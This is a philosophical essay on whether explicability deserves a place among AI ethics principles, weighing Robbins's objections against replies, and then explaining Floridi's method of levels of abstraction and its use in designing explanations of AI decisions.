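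A better reason for listing explicability separately is that the medical duty to inform assumes someone has the information. A surgeon tells her patient the risks as she knows them. If a bank uses a neural network, nobody may know why it refused an applicant, and a duty to pass on what one knows is then easy to satisfy but does little for the applicant. Someone has to make sure that the knowledge exists. This duty falls mainly on the people who design the system and the managers who buy it, perhaps years before the applicant applies. The critics can derive it from autonomy and justice too, so it does not refute them. But it requires something different from the doctor's duty and falls on different people, and a developer who read only the four medical principles could easily miss it.

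Writers on health law seem to find such considerations persuasive. The 2025 paper *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* still treats explicability as a necessary addition to the four principles, and connects it with informed consent, device certification and liability. The critics are probably right about where explicability gets its moral force, but that doesn't mean people writing guidance for developers should drop it from the list.

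### Decisions and decision-makers

Robbins asks what a principle of explicability would apply to, though he does not object to derived principles as such. He thinks the principle calls for an explanation that gives the considerations that contributed to a decision, because a person needs these to judge whether the decision was justified. Neither a description of the calculation nor the system's record of success would help her do this. If the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient, Robbins says, nobody would accept the surgeon's reputation as an explanation.

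Robbins expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, because she has hurt someone, but he doesn't mind when she suddenly starts to dance and can't say why. It would be absurd to conclude that children in general must be explicable. Whether an action requires an explanation depends on the harm it may do. Robbins thinks the same is true of AI. Declining a loan requires an explanation whether a clerk or a computer does it. Supporters of explicability partly concede this when they restrict their principle to decisions that significantly affect people, as Floridi and colleagues do with "socially significant decisions". Robbins argues that once they specify which decisions those are, their principle is about decisions and no longer has anything to do with AI.

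Robbins is right that the stakes of a decision create the need for an explanation. But the comparison with a child leaves out a practical difference. A father can wait until his daughter has hit somebody to ask her why, whereas a bank that waits until an applicant complains may be unable to get a reason from its model or work one out. If some decisions require explanations, the people who build or choose the system have to prepare for them in advance, so they have a duty concerning the system itself. Robbins himself says that people should not use opaque trained models for any decision that requires an explanation. This is a rule about which systems to use, and it is stricter than anything in the AI4People paper.

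Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, builds the restriction into the principle. Cheon treats explicability as a prima facie duty to make trained models explicable when people use them in morally significant situations, above all to assess someone's abilities or character in ways that affect their life. Like the other principles, it can be outweighed. A hospital might justifiably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to a more explicable one, and an emergency service may have no time to wait for an explanation. Fully explaining a hiring decision might also expose private facts about the applicants. This version avoids Robbins's objection about scope, but it does not answer the charge of redundancy, because Cheon defends it by appealing to other values (autonomy and trustworthiness).

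Robbins's symmetry between people and machines raises another difficulty, because doctors often rely on hunches they cannot put into words. If unintelligible decisions are wrong, then much of ordinary medicine is wrong. If they are acceptable from a doctor, it is not obvious why they should be unacceptable from a trained model. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* answers that even when a doctor can't explain her decision, we can usually explain it from her social surroundings, such as her training and the norms of her profession. This only partly resolves the difficulty, because professional norms explain why doctors in general order a certain test, but not always why this doctor ordered it for this patient. An applicant who asks why she was refused wants an explanation of her particular case.

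### Uses where little is at stake

Robbins also argues that requiring all AI to be explicable would deprive people of useful systems that do little or no harm. One of his examples is a trained model that flags suspicious credit card payments. When it flags one, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms that she made the payment. Mistakes are annoying, but the customer can correct them. Robbins sees no reason to demand an explanation, because people care only about whether the model catches fraud better than other methods would.

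Robbins also discusses a model that classifies moles in photographs as malignant or not. In the tests he cites, it does this better than dermatologists. A malignant classification leads to a biopsy. Dermatologists have rules of thumb about size, colour and shape, but they find it hard to say what makes a mole look malignant, and nobody requires them to. Robbins sees no reason to ask more of a model that outperforms them. He makes the same case for a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about thirty seconds faster.

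Hardly anyone disagrees with Robbins about trivial uses. He doubts that the principles were meant to cover all AI, and Cheon agrees that nobody has a duty to make a Go-playing program explicable. The medical examples are more doubtful because they cover only one kind of error. If the model classifies a harmless mole as malignant, a biopsy will catch the mistake. But if it classifies a melanoma as harmless, the patient may not get a biopsy, which would leave the cancer undetected. The emergency program raises a similar problem. Robbins mentions in a footnote that operators who come to rely on it may stop noticing cardiac arrests they would once have caught.

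Robbins also reports that the mole classifier does worse on dark skin, but he does not regard this as a problem of explicability, because the model is performing badly for some patients rather than using skin colour as a reason for its decisions. This is fair if explicability means only the reasons for a single decision, but Floridi and colleagues also include how a system works and who is accountable for it. The classifier's failure on dark skin is surely part of how it works, and the patients it fails will want to know who released it. Robbins would not object, since he says that one can support openness about training data and testing without supporting a principle of explicability. His arguments are therefore aimed at a narrower principle than the one Floridi and colleagues proposed, and they hardly address its accountability half.

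The mole example rests on a more general idea, that accuracy is what matters in medicine. The bioethicist Alex London has defended this idea at length. Doctors often don't know how a treatment works, but evidence that it does work justifies prescribing it. *“Just” accuracy?*, a 2022 reply to this view, argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce medical resources. A patient whose drug works has little to complain about, but when a model ranks patients for the last intensive care bed, even a very accurate ranking leaves somebody without one, and she or her family can reasonably ask why she was ranked lower.

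Herzog (2022), in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, opposes the notion that "whatever heals is right". He argues that explicable systems strengthen autonomy, beneficence and fairness, both in direct contact between patient and physician and over the longer term, because they allow medical practice to inform science. Robbins accepts that doctors can learn from explanations, but he thinks this value is epistemic and creates no moral obligation. Epistemic and moral value are hard to separate in medicine. If understanding why a model recognises melanoma would help doctors save patients in ten years' time, beneficence gives them a moral reason to find out, though it may be a weaker reason than the duty not to harm current patients.

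### Checking an explanation

Robbins's most original argument is the "catch" of his title, an allusion to Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*. He imagines that a bank spends millions on a trained model that explains its decisions and loses none of its power by doing so. It rejects an application and gives as its reasons that the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. The loan officer sees at once that these are terrible reasons and overrules the model. The model accepts another application because the applicant has low debts compared with her savings and a high income compared with her rent, and the officer approves. The argument then runs as follows:

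1. An explanation lets a person control a decision only if she can tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable.
2. To tell this, she must already know which considerations are acceptable for decisions of that kind.
3. If she knows that, the bank can write those considerations into an ordinary rule-based program.
4. So wherever explanations would be useful for control, the bank has no need of a trained model.

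The weak step is the third, because a list of acceptable considerations doesn't say how much each of them should count. Take the two ratios that Robbins approves of, debt to savings and income to rent, and suppose that the bank scores applicants with the weighted sum

s = w₁ × (debt to savings) + w₂ × (income to rent)

where w₁ is negative and w₂ is positive. Anna has modest debts and a modest income for her rent. Ben has more of both.

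| Applicant | Debt to savings | Income to rent | Score if w₁ = −1, w₂ = 2 | Score if w₁ = −2, w₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 7 | −1 |

If the bank can make only one loan, it will lend to Ben under the first pair of weights and to Anna under the second. Both pairs use only approved considerations, and both move the score in the right direction. A loan officer could know that debt is relevant and height isn't without knowing which pair predicts repayment better. People use trained models to find that out from past loans.

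Robbins could answer that the bank should estimate the weights from its records and write them into a simple program that anyone can read. He says in a note that his target is deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, so he need not object to a weighted sum. But he would then have to give up his claim that knowing the acceptable considerations makes learning from data unnecessary. He would be arguing only for simple trained models over opaque ones, which is close to Cynthia Rudin's position, and someone who accepts the principle of explicability can welcome that argument.

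The second step also overstates what someone must know to judge an explanation. The officer who rejected the explanation about height and neighbourhood only had to recognise a bad reason for a lending decision, not list all the good ones. An appeal court may overturn a decision because the official took a bribe, even if it could not write a rule that decides every such case correctly. Similarly, an explanation of an opaque model can show people that it used a forbidden reason, even if they have no theory of how much each factor should count.

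An explanation is much less useful for confirming that a decision was right, and here the catch does identify a real limit. If an explanation shows that the model gave 60% of the weight to debt and 40% to income, a loan officer who doesn't know the correct proportions has no basis for objecting and learns little about whether the decision was sound.

Robbins considers a third possibility, in which a person can't tell whether a reason is good or bad. A diagnostic model might rely on a very specific eye colour. Doctors would have to test whether that colour is really associated with the disease, and if it was, they could add it to their own methods or to a rule-based program. He counts this as scientific discovery, not control over the diagnosis. But a doctor who sees the strange reason can also order another test before she treats the patient. The explanation then gives her some control over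 the decision, even though she didn't know whether eye colour was an acceptable reason.

### The person in control

For Robbins, the ethical purpose of an explanation is "meaningful human control", a phrase he takes from debates about autonomous weapons. A person has such control, in his sense, if she can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule what the system decides, so the explanation should go to whoever is using the system. If a model finds a brain tumour and highlights the parts of the scan that led to the diagnosis, the highlighting is useful to the physician, who has to answer for the diagnosis, but probably useless to the patient. The refused loan applicant might find it interesting that her debts were high relative to her income, but she can't evaluate that reason because she doesn't know what ratio should lead a bank to refuse a loan.

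Cheon thinks that Robbins has described one purpose of explicability and mistaken it for the only one. The loan officer does need explanations to make her own informed decision, but the applicant needs them to have warranted trust in the decision. Cheon distinguishes warranted trust from mere trust, which a bank might win with a soothing letter. Trust is warranted only if its object is trustworthy. Following the philosopher Karen Jones, Cheon says that being trustworthy requires both competence at the task and responsiveness to the fact that someone is counting on you. A trained model can't be responsive in this way, but the larger system of developers, bank staff and regulators around it can be.

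Cheon's case for giving loan applicants an explanation is less secure than Cheon suggests. Cheon grants that people can justifiably trust a pill whose mechanism nobody knows if tests have shown it to be safe and effective. Cheon argues that loans are different because applicants also expect the process to be fair, and nobody can check the fairness of an opaque process. But an independent inspector might check it on the applicants' behalf. Hayes defends such an arrangement, "qualified transparency", in which a company opens its system to an expert agency, which reports its findings to the public. An applicant's trust could then be justified without her seeing an explanation of her own case.

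The applicant has a stronger claim to an explanation on other grounds, because she knows things about herself that the loan officer does not. If a clerk mistyped her income, the debt-to-income ratio in the explanation will be wrong, and she can see this without knowing what ratio banks should accept. The officer, though an expert, will see a high ratio and a sensible refusal. In a footnote, Robbins allows that people subject to a decision should sometimes receive an explanation so that they can contest mistakes or learn what to change, but he treats this as a separate ethical goal. Yet it bears directly on control as he defines it, since an officer can hardly overrule a decision for a good reason that only the applicant can supply. A full answer would have to say which explanation suits which receiver.

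### Outputs that people can verify

*When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins 2025) approaches the question through the system's outputs, some of which are verifiable. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a cat, and a biopsy shows whether a mole was cancerous. A move in a game is verifiable through the result of the game. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that a human player would have had an estimated one chance in 10,000 of choosing. It looked strange or bad to the people watching, but proved brilliant later in the game.

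Other outputs are non-verifiable. When a program picks the best candidate for a job, the employer can't check the choice by waiting to see how the candidate performs, since a rejected candidate might have done better. Robbins calls such outputs "ideals" and includes loan refusals and the products of generative AI among them. A reader can check the factual claims in a generated text, but there is no fact about whether the text as a whole is the correct one.

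He then argues that explanations have no ethical value in either case. If an output is verifiable, people can check it directly, and they gain nothing ethically from knowing how the system arrived at it. If it is not verifiable, an explanation would be valuable, but the available techniques can't provide a reliable one. These are post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a particular output of an opaque model. He compares them to a translator whose source language nobody else can read. The model has found patterns that people can't put into words, so no one can check whether the method describes them accurately. He also cites a 2024 experiment in which people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning made classifications with or without SHAP explanations. The explanations confused the people who received them, and they did no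 better than the group that received none.

The distinction between outputs that can be verified and outputs that can't is useful, but it does not sort decisions as neatly as the examples suggest, because the same model can produce both. When a bank's model approves a loan, the bank later learns whether the customer repays, but when it refuses one, nobody learns whether she would have repaid. The people with the most reason to complain are therefore those whose decisions can't be verified.

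The comparison with translation is also too pessimistic. A traveller who speaks no German can test a phrasebook by asking for the station and seeing where people send her. Similarly, if a SHAP explanation lists debt as the main reason for a refusal, the bank can lower the debt figure, run the application again and see whether the result changes. This test would catch some bad explanations, though it would not show that an explanation is faithful in every respect.

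His worry about proxies is harder to answer. A bank would not normally give its model the applicant's race, but the model may reconstruct it from her address, her name or a combination of facts that nobody has connected with race. The explanation would then list only innocent-looking considerations, and the officer would approve it. This weakens the reply to the catch, because an officer can reject a forbidden reason only if she recognises it. The regulator's count of refusals is a better way to find such a pattern than reading explanations one at a time.

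In the 2025 paper, Robbins also makes a concession that weakens his 2019 argument. He observes that hiring committees can reasonably disagree about how much weight to give a consideration, for instance whether a researcher's citation count predicts her future work. If so, knowing which considerations are acceptable does not provide a rule to program, even for the jobs he thinks machines should leave alone. He concludes that when people need to be able to interpret a decision, the straightforward remedy is to avoid opaque models. He thus rejects post-hoc explanations but leaves the demand for intelligibility in place for the decisions where Floridi and colleagues most wanted it.

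## How the method of levels of abstraction works

A loan officer and a refused applicant can need different explanations of the same decision, and both explanations can be correct. Long before he wrote about explicability, Floridi worked on a general method for handling several correct descriptions of one thing. He and Jeff Sanders, an Oxford computer scientist, set it out in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004). Floridi published a revised version, *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2008), under his own name, though he wrote that Sanders should count as a co-author. A level of abstraction (LoA) is, roughly, the list of features that someone has chosen to consider when describing something. People who use the method state that list before they argue about the thing they are describing.

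### From programming to philosophy

The idea comes from programming. Nobody can hold a large program in mind, so programmers first describe in simple terms what it should do and then add detail step by step. They need to know that the detailed version still does what the simple one describes. Researchers in Formal Methods, a branch of computer science, prove this mathematically, using a technique called simulation to relate one level to the next. These proofs establish that the levels agree in behaviour, and Floridi and Sanders made that agreement part of their definition. In *The Ethics of Information* (2013), Floridi names articles by Edsger Dijkstra (1968) and David Parnas (1972) as the classic introductions to the concept.

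Abstraction in computing differs slightly from abstraction in mathematics. In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, Floridi borrows the distinction from Colburn and Shute, who hold that mathematicians neglect information while computer scientists hide it. A geometer doesn't care what a triangle is made of. A programmer who writes a tool for storing lists decides which parts of it other programmers can see, but the hidden parts still exist. Floridi prefers to call this selecting information, because the designer chooses what people can observe.

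Floridi and Sanders needed the method to define an agent. They wanted to count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it changes state. But a rock doesn't respond to anything if we watch it for ten seconds from ten metres away, whereas over a longer period it absorbs and releases heat and erodes. A program that learns seems to change its own rules if we observe only its exchanges with its environment, but someone who reads the code sees it following fixed rules. Two people could argue about such a program without noticing that they were observing different things.

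Floridi and Sanders also wanted to defend talk of levels against its critics. Philosophers have divided the world into levels since antiquity, and in the 1970s, as computing spread, this became a standard approach in both science and philosophy. By 2003, however, John Heil and Jonathan Schaffer had cast serious doubt on the idea that reality itself has levels. Floridi and Sanders largely accept these criticisms, but reply that we can still describe things at different levels without supposing that the things themselves have levels.

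### Typed variables and observables

Floridi's main example, wine, goes back to Pierre Gassendi's objections to Descartes. Gassendi argued that anyone who wants more than common knowledge of wine must explain how spirits, tartar and other ingredients make it up, not just call it a sweet, intoxicating liquid pressed from grapes. A chemist needs that explanation, but a person choosing a bottle for dinner needs other information.

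The smallest unit in the method is a typed variable, which consists of a name and a set of all the values that the variable may take. This set is its type. We write x : X to mean that x is a variable of type X, for example

tannin : {low, medium, high}

Two typed variables are equal only if they have the same name and the same set of values. If another taster scores tannin on a different scale, such as 1 to 10, she is using a different variable, even though both tasters call it "tannin".

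Some descriptions do not yield a usable variable. Floridi adapts an example from Bertrand Russell, in which we try to pick out the beauticians who depilate exactly those people who do not depilate themselves. Such a beautician would depilate herself if and only if she did not, which is a contradiction. Floridi calls such a variable ill-typed, because we cannot give it well-defined values.

An observable is a typed variable together with a statement of which feature of the system being studied it represents. Suppose Peter in Oxford and Ann in Rome both introduce a variable h whose values are rational numbers. Peter uses it for a person's height in feet, and Ann uses it for height in metres. They have the same typed variable but different observables, since the same person gets a different number from each. Despite the name, an observable need not be perceptible. The price of a wine and the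 home address of a fictional detective are both observables. Floridi calls an observable discrete if it has finitely many possible values and analogue otherwise.

### The level of abstraction and its behaviour

An LoA is a finite, non-empty, unordered set of observables. Floridi describes one LoA for tasting wine, one for purchasing it and one for "cellaring" it, or storing and serving it. He lists suitable observables for each, but he and Sanders leave most of the value sets to the reader. The table shortens his lists and fills in some possible values.

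| LoA | Observable | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Tasting | colour | {red, white, rosé} |
| | sweetness | {dry, medium, sweet} |
| | acidity | {low, medium, high} |
| | tannin | {low, medium, high} |
| Purchasing | maker | the names in a merchant's catalogue |
| | vintage | {2000, 2001, …, 2026} |
| | price per bottle | {£1, £2, …, £500} |
| | bottles on offer | {0, 1, …, 144} |
| Cellaring | maker | the names in a merchant's catalogue |
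| | drinking window | pairs of years between 2000 and 2060 |
| | serving temperature | {6°C, 7°C, …, 18°C} |
| | bottles left | {0, 1, …, 144} |

The tasting LoA allows 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations of values, but not all of them occur in real wines. Floridi's example is that a wine can't be both white and highly tannic. We can write this as a predicate, a condition that each combination either meets or fails:

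p(colour, sweetness, acidity, tannin) = not (colour = white and tannin = high)

The predicate excludes nine combinations, one for each pairing of sweetness and acidity, and leaves 72. Floridi calls the predicate the *behaviour* of the system at that LoA, and the 72 remaining combinations the *system behaviours*. An LoA together with such a predicate is a moderated LoA. A predicate can also constrain analogue observables. If h is a person's height in feet, the predicate might be 0 < h < 9.

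Physicists usually describe behaviour with differential equations, which suit quantities that change smoothly. With discrete observables, changing a single value can have a large and abrupt effect, so there is no rate of change to calculate. Floridi therefore thinks that his method can do for discrete systems what calculus has done for analogue ones. This seems a bit overstated, because calculus includes techniques for solving its equations, whereas the method specifies what form a description should take but leaves us to find the right predicate.

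The predicate can also turn out to be false. Some winemakers leave white grapes to ferment on their skins, which produces an amber wine with plenty of tannin. When a predicate fails, Floridi says, either the behaviour is wrong or we have chosen unsuitable observables. A taster who tries one of these wines could drop the rule about white wine, or keep it and add "orange" to the list of colours.

### Which questions an LoA lets people answer

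When the taster fills in the values for a particular bottle, say red, dry, medium acidity and high tannin, she obtains information about the wine at the tasting LoA. This account calls that information an LoA model. Her choice of LoA determines what kind of information the LoA model can contain. Floridi regards this as one of the method's main benefits, because it lets people see in advance which questions make sense and which they could in principle answer.

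| Question | Tasting | Purchasing | Cellaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the wine dry? | yes | no | no |
| How much would twelve bottles cost? | no | yes | no |
| Who made it? | no | yes | yes |
| Should we drink it this year? | no | no | yes |
| Is it worth the price? | no | no | no |
| Has it improved since last year? | no | no | no |

The last two questions are sensible, but no single LoA in the table is enough to answer them. To judge whether the wine is worth its price, we need the tasting and purchasing LoAs together. To judge whether it has improved, we need a series of tastings, or a more complicated observable that Floridi writes as a function from years to quality. To judge whether the grape pickers earned a decent wage, we need to add an observable, because even all three LoAs combined are not enough.

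People can also talk past each other by leaving the LoA unstated. If a taster calls a wine good and a merchant calls it bad because nobody buys it, they may not disagree. Floridi applies this diagnosis to a puzzle in Kant, who gave apparently sound arguments both that the world has a beginning in time and that it has none. He argues that both sides go wrong by asking about the world independently of any LoA. In his view, finite or infinite extent is a feature of the interface through which we study the world, so neither conclusion is tenable.

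The merchant and the taster are a more convincing example than Kant, because their dispute disappears once they state their LoAs. Two cosmologists, by contrast, might agree on all their observables and still disagree about whether the universe had a beginning, without obviously being confused. Floridi concedes that the method will not solve philosophical problems mechanically, since he thinks genuine ones always leave room for reasonable disagreement.

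### Gradients of abstraction

Floridi defines a gradient of abstractions to describe how several LoAs fit together. A gradient is a finite set of moderated LoAs, L₀, L₁, …, Lₙ₋₁, with relations that link the observables of one LoA to those of another. He calls the more detailed LoAs "lower" and the more abstract ones "higher".

Take his two simplest descriptions of wine. L₀ has one observable, kind, with the values {red, white, rosé}. L₁ also has one observable, with the values {still red, sparkling red, still white, sparkling white, still rosé, sparkling rosé}. A relation R pairs each abstract value with its two detailed versions, so that R(red, still red) holds and R(red, still white) does not. With R we can translate a predicate p about the abstract values into one about the detailed values:

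P_R(p)(c) = ∃a (R(a, c) ∧ p(a))

In words, a detailed value c meets the translated condition if there is some abstract value a that R pairs with c and that meets the original condition. If p₀ is the behaviour at L₀ and p₁ the behaviour at L₁, the two LoAs form a gradient only if

p₁ ⇒ P_R(p₀)

so that whatever the detailed description allows, the abstract one must allow too.

Suppose p₀ describes a shop that sells red and white wine but no rosé. The translated predicate then allows still red, sparkling red, still white and sparkling white. If p₁ lists still red, still white and sparkling white, the condition holds, and we also learn that the shop has no sparkling red. If p₁ also lists sparkling rosé, the condition fails, and one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

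The relations must also work in both directions, so that the relation from L₁ to L₀ is R reversed. The 2004 definition linked one variable to another but not their values, so there was no way to tell that sparkling red is a kind of red. The 2008 version also requires links between the values, an addition for which Floridi thanks Jesse Hughes.

This example is a *nested* gradient. In a nested gradient only neighbouring LoAs are linked, and the link back from the detailed LoA to the abstract one is a surjective function. Every detailed value therefore belongs to exactly one abstract value, and every abstract value has at least one detailed version. In a *disjoint* gradient, the LoAs have no observables in common and the relations are empty. The tasting and purchasing LoAs are disjoint. The purchasing and cellaring LoAs are not, because both include the maker. (If we applied the condition literally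 to a disjoint gradient, where R pairs nothing with anything, it would rule out every wine. Floridi must mean it only for LoAs with some link between them.)

Floridi first calls the consistency requirements "quite weak" and later describes the condition as "remarkably strong". The shop example suggests that the first judgement is right, because the condition rules out a detailed description that allows too much but not one that leaves things out. If p₁ allowed only still white, the condition would hold, even though under p₀ the shop also sells red wine.

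Floridi uses a game of chess to illustrate how two views can complement each other. One observer sees only which pieces stand on each file, the columns that run from player to player, and the other sees only which pieces stand on each rank, the rows that run across. To the first observer, a rook that moves along its file seems to stand still, and captures seem to happen at random. Floridi holds that combining the two views recovers the original game, but this works only if the observers can tell one white pawn from another. If they see only the kind of piece, they cannot distinguish the two most common opening moves, which advance the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. In both cases, the first observer sees no change and the second sees a pawn go from the second rank to the fourth. Similarly, someone with a pile of tasting notes and a separate price list can't judge value for money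 until she knows which note belongs to which price.

The condition also creates a problem for an early application of the method. Floridi and Sanders call a behaviour *emergent* if it occurs at the detailed LoA of a nested gradient but its translation breaks the predicate at the abstract one. In their example, one LoA records a single coin toss as heads or tails, and the other records a long list of tosses. Only the second lets anybody judge whether the coin is fair. But in a nested gradient the condition guarantees that the translation of every allowed detailed behaviour satisfies the abstract predicate, so by their own definitions nothing could be emergent. The coin example supports the simpler claim that a person who observes single tosses has no observable for fairness.

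### Other kinds of level

Other writers had used "level" in several ways, and Floridi takes some care to separate LoAs from three older ideas.

Levels of abstraction (LoAs) differ from levels of organisation, which supposedly belong to the thing itself. A biologist who says that organs consist of tissues and tissues of cells is making a claim about how bodies are built. Floridi writes in his conclusion that "Nature does not know about LoAs either", and using the tasting and purchasing LoAs does not require believing that wine contains a layer of flavour and a layer of price.

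Levels of explanation depend on what the people involved want to understand or do. A teacher and a student approach the same exam question differently, and a beginner's manual can cover how to use a machine but not why it works. Floridi's treatment is somewhat confusing because he calls a level of explanation "an important kind of LoA" and then warns readers not to confuse the two. The most sensible reading is probably that the aim of an explanation guides the choice of observables but is not the same thing as that choice. A sommelier training a waiter has a different aim from one answering a guest, but both could use the tasting LoA.

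Floridi makes a related complaint about David Marr, whose work on vision made it common to study any information-processing system at three levels: what the system computes, by which procedure, and in what physical form. He thinks these levels would fit easily into a gradient of abstractions. But he objects that Marr and similar writers treat their own levels as the right ones because they assume, without argument, that the system is organised that way.

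The third idea is a conceptual scheme, which Donald Davidson described as a system of categories through which a community organises its experience. Such schemes were supposed to be inescapable for the people who used them and untranslatable for everyone else, and Davidson argued that no such scheme could exist. LoAs are much easier to change, as a wine taster does when she turns to a price list. They also require neither a language nor a mind, since Floridi counts a thermometer as operating at a fixed LoA. Like the older idea, though, his account allows for untranslatability, because he thinks some LoAs cannot be translated into others. This causes no problem with wine, because we can look up a bottle's price even though we can't work it out from the acidity.

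### The charge of relativism

If every description depends on an LoA that people choose, it may seem that anyone can defend any description by choosing a suitable LoA. For example, a merchant selling sour wine could answer complaints by saying that the wine is excellent at his LoA, which covers only the maker and the vintage.

Part of Floridi's answer is that choosing an observable does not settle its value. In *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework*, a set of replies to critics, Floridi (2010) writes that once we have specified the observables, how they behave is a matter of "discovery, not construction or invention". For example, the merchant can leave acidity out of his description, but if he includes it, he can't decide that it is low.

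Floridi also denies that all LoAs are equally good. In the 2008 paper he proposes comparing them by how well they cohere with one another, how fully they use the available data, and how well they meet the requirements of explanation and prediction. In *The Ethics of Information* he puts more weight on purpose. When Bob asks Alice for her telephone number, she might give it with or without the country code, and the better choice depends on where he will be calling from. A string of letters would be no use to him. Floridi calls this position "relationism". The right description depends on the purpose, but that doesn't make every description acceptable. By this standard the merchant's reply fails, because his customers want to know whether they will enjoy the wine, and the tasting LoA serves that purpose better than his.

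Floridi adds that people can correctly compare two analyses only if both use the same LoA. This is compatible with ranking different LoAs, because comparing analyses is different from comparing the LoAs they use. For example, we can check one taster's note against another's because both describe the same four features, and we can separately ask whether those were the right features to describe.

This answers the charge that any LoA is as good as any other, but only once somebody has stated a purpose, and the method can't rank purposes. The merchant wants to sell his stock, and a description that leaves out acidity may be right for that purpose. He and his customers can agree about which LoA serves which purpose and still disagree about which description should go on the label. Such disagreement matters more when a bank chooses an LoA for explaining a refusal, because its purposes may conflict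 with the applicant's.

One way to avoid the difficulty would be to show that some LoAs are natural and so have a better claim than others, regardless of purpose. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter in Hilmi Demir's edited volume of critical essays on Floridi, argues that there are no natural LoAs. Floridi leaves open why certain LoAs, such as our everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, seem privileged. His reply to the relativist doesn't need natural LoAs, but without them it depends entirely on the purpose.

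### Van Leeuwen's annotations

Formally, an LoA is a set of observables, each with a name, a set of values and a statement of the feature it represents. This definition does not mention purpose. In 2014 the computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen questioned whether it makes clear enough what an LoA is and how to specify one. He proposed that people attach annotations to their LoAs. An annotation lies outside the formal definition and states the perspective the reader should take towards the LoA. Van Leeuwen thought annotations would also express information about meaning that the set of observables leaves out, and clarify how LoAs relate to one another.

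It might be necessary to annotate a level of abstraction (LoA) with its purpose. Suppose a restaurant lists the maker, vintage and number of bottles left for every wine in its cellar. The owner uses the list to decide what to reorder, and a tax inspector uses it to value the stock. The observables are the same, so by Floridi's definition the owner and the inspector share a single LoA. But if two bottles of a popular wine are left, the owner sees a reason to order more, while the inspector sees two taxable items. An annotation such as "for reordering" would record this difference.

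Floridi already requires an interpretation, but only for each observable separately. He writes that an LoA whose variables were called simply x, y and z would give readers no hint of what it was about, and he accepts that the interpretation has to be informal. Van Leeuwen's annotation covers the whole set of observables, and the purpose belongs there if purposes make one LoA better than another. The criticism seems right on this point, and fairly easy for Floridi to accept.

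It is less clear how annotations would work within a gradient. The condition that links two LoAs compares their predicates, which do not include the annotations, so two LoAs could meet the condition even if their annotations required incompatible readings. A more rigorous notation might help with the links. *The Minimal Levels of Abstraction in the History of Modern Computing* (2014), for instance, restates the method in category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them. But a better theory of mappings would not determine which perspective to adopt.

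Van Leeuwen's analysis of abstract machines also includes a case in which the number of LoAs is unbounded. Floridi's definition of a gradient permits only a finite set of LoAs, and he says in a note that he has not considered infinite sets. He says he doesn't know whether every complex system can be approximated at finer and finer LoAs, and suggests that minds and societies might be exceptions.

The larger limitation is that an annotation records a choice without justifying it. Readers can learn from it that the restaurant's list is for reordering, but not whether the owner should have kept that list rather than one that included, say, the price paid for each bottle. Someone has to decide what the description is for, and anyone who disagrees with that decision will need an argument from outside the method.

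## Choosing a level of abstraction for an explanation of AI

An annotation can record what a description is for, but the writer still has to decide which observables suit that purpose. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020) address this decision for explanations of AI systems in *How to Design AI for Social Good*. They searched the literature for projects that used AI on social problems, selected 27, and drew seven recommendations for designers from them. The fourth is to pursue explicability by choosing a suitable level of abstraction, which combines two strands of Floridi's work.

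Any explanation of a system describes it through some set of observables, called a level of abstraction. Whether a level is useful depends on what the explanation is for and who will receive it, so a designer has to settle both before choosing one. Otherwise, she may produce an explanation that is true but that nobody can use.

### The parts of an explanation

Floridi and colleagues divide a theory, and hence any explanation, into five components:

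- The system is the thing that someone wants to explain.
- The purpose is what the explanation is for.
- The LoA is the set of observables through which the explainer describes the system.
- The LoA model is the information she obtains by analysing the system at that LoA.
- The structure consists of the features of the system that the LoA model identifies.

One of their cases is a trained model that predicts which school students are likely to fail. Its designers used concepts that school officials already worked with, such as grade averages and socio-economic categories, and these concepts make up the level of abstraction (LoA). The LoA model contains a particular student's information, and the structure it identifies is that her grades, poor attendance and background predict her failure.

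Each choice limits the next. If the purpose is to explain which machine-learning technique the designers used, the observables have to concern techniques, and an explanation built from them won't include the student's attendance, however much detail the designers add.

The purpose of an explanation is also different from the goal of the system. The goal of the school's system is to find students at risk. An official might want an explanation of it to decide whether to phone a student's parents, while a researcher might want one to copy the system elsewhere.

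The school example doesn't make clear whether the system being explained is the students or the trained model. "Poor attendance predicts failure" is a claim about students, while "Poor attendance raised this student's risk score" is a claim about the model. One kind of claim can be true when the other is false. The hospital model, for example, had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk from pneumonia. The doctors needed to know that the model did this, even though it was dangerously false that patients with asthma were at low risk. Anyone who uses the five-part scheme to explain an AI system should therefore state at the start that the explanation is about the AI system itself.

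### Observables that fail the receiver

An explanation can fail because the receiver doesn't know its observables. Most loan applicants would learn nothing from a letter that gave their log-odds. An explanation can also fail because the receiver knows a label but attaches another meaning to it. If the bank uses "income" to mean income after tax and the applicant reads it as income before tax, they are in the same position as Peter and Ann, who both wrote *h* for height but measured it in different units.

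Other observables are clear but irrelevant to her, such as the date on which the bank last retrained its model. Sometimes the receiver accepts the concepts but wants a different amount of detail. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, give the example of a navigation system that directs a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a traffic message about an accident. An engineer could find the reason in the full message log, but the average driver couldn't. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident would probably be enough for the driver.

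An explanation can also be too coarse. If a refusal letter gives "insufficient creditworthiness" as the reason, it uses an observable with two values, sufficient and insufficient, and the applicant learns little beyond the fact that she was refused.

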